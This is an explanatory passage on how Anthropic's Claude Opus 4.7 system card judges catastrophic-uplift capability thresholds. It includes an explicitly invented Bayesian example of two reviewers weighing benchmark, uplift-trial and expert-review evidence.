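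Anterola and colleagues describe the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which considers two thresholds. The lower one concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold, but continues to treat it as crossed, as it has since Claude Opus 4. The upper one concerns significant help for expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledges that, read literally, many models already provide "significant help" of this kind. It argues that this reading misses the risk the policy addresses, and concludes that Opus 4.7 hasn't crossed the upper threshold.

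Treating the lower threshold as crossed without clear evidence is a reasonable precaution, similar to a regulator acting on a small probability of a large loss. OpenAI also did this with GPT-5. But neither company gave a probability that the threshold had been crossed, so outsiders can't tell whether they acted on a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

The conclusion about the upper threshold depends on both the test results and how Anthropic interprets its own wording. If two people agree on what the threshold means, a Bayesian analysis could show where they disagree about the evidence, but it can't settle what the threshold should mean.

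In an invented example, a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that a model has crossed a threshold. The reviewer assigns likelihood ratios of 4 to its benchmark results, 1.5 to an uplift trial and 0.5 to an expert review that found no plan likely to succeed. If the three results are independent given whether the model has crossed the threshold, the probability rises to 43%. A second reviewer accepts everything except the benchmark ratio, which they set to 1 because they think models below the threshold would be just as likely to get the same scores, and arrives at 16%. The two reviewers differ only on the benchmark ratio, so that is the judgement they need to discuss.
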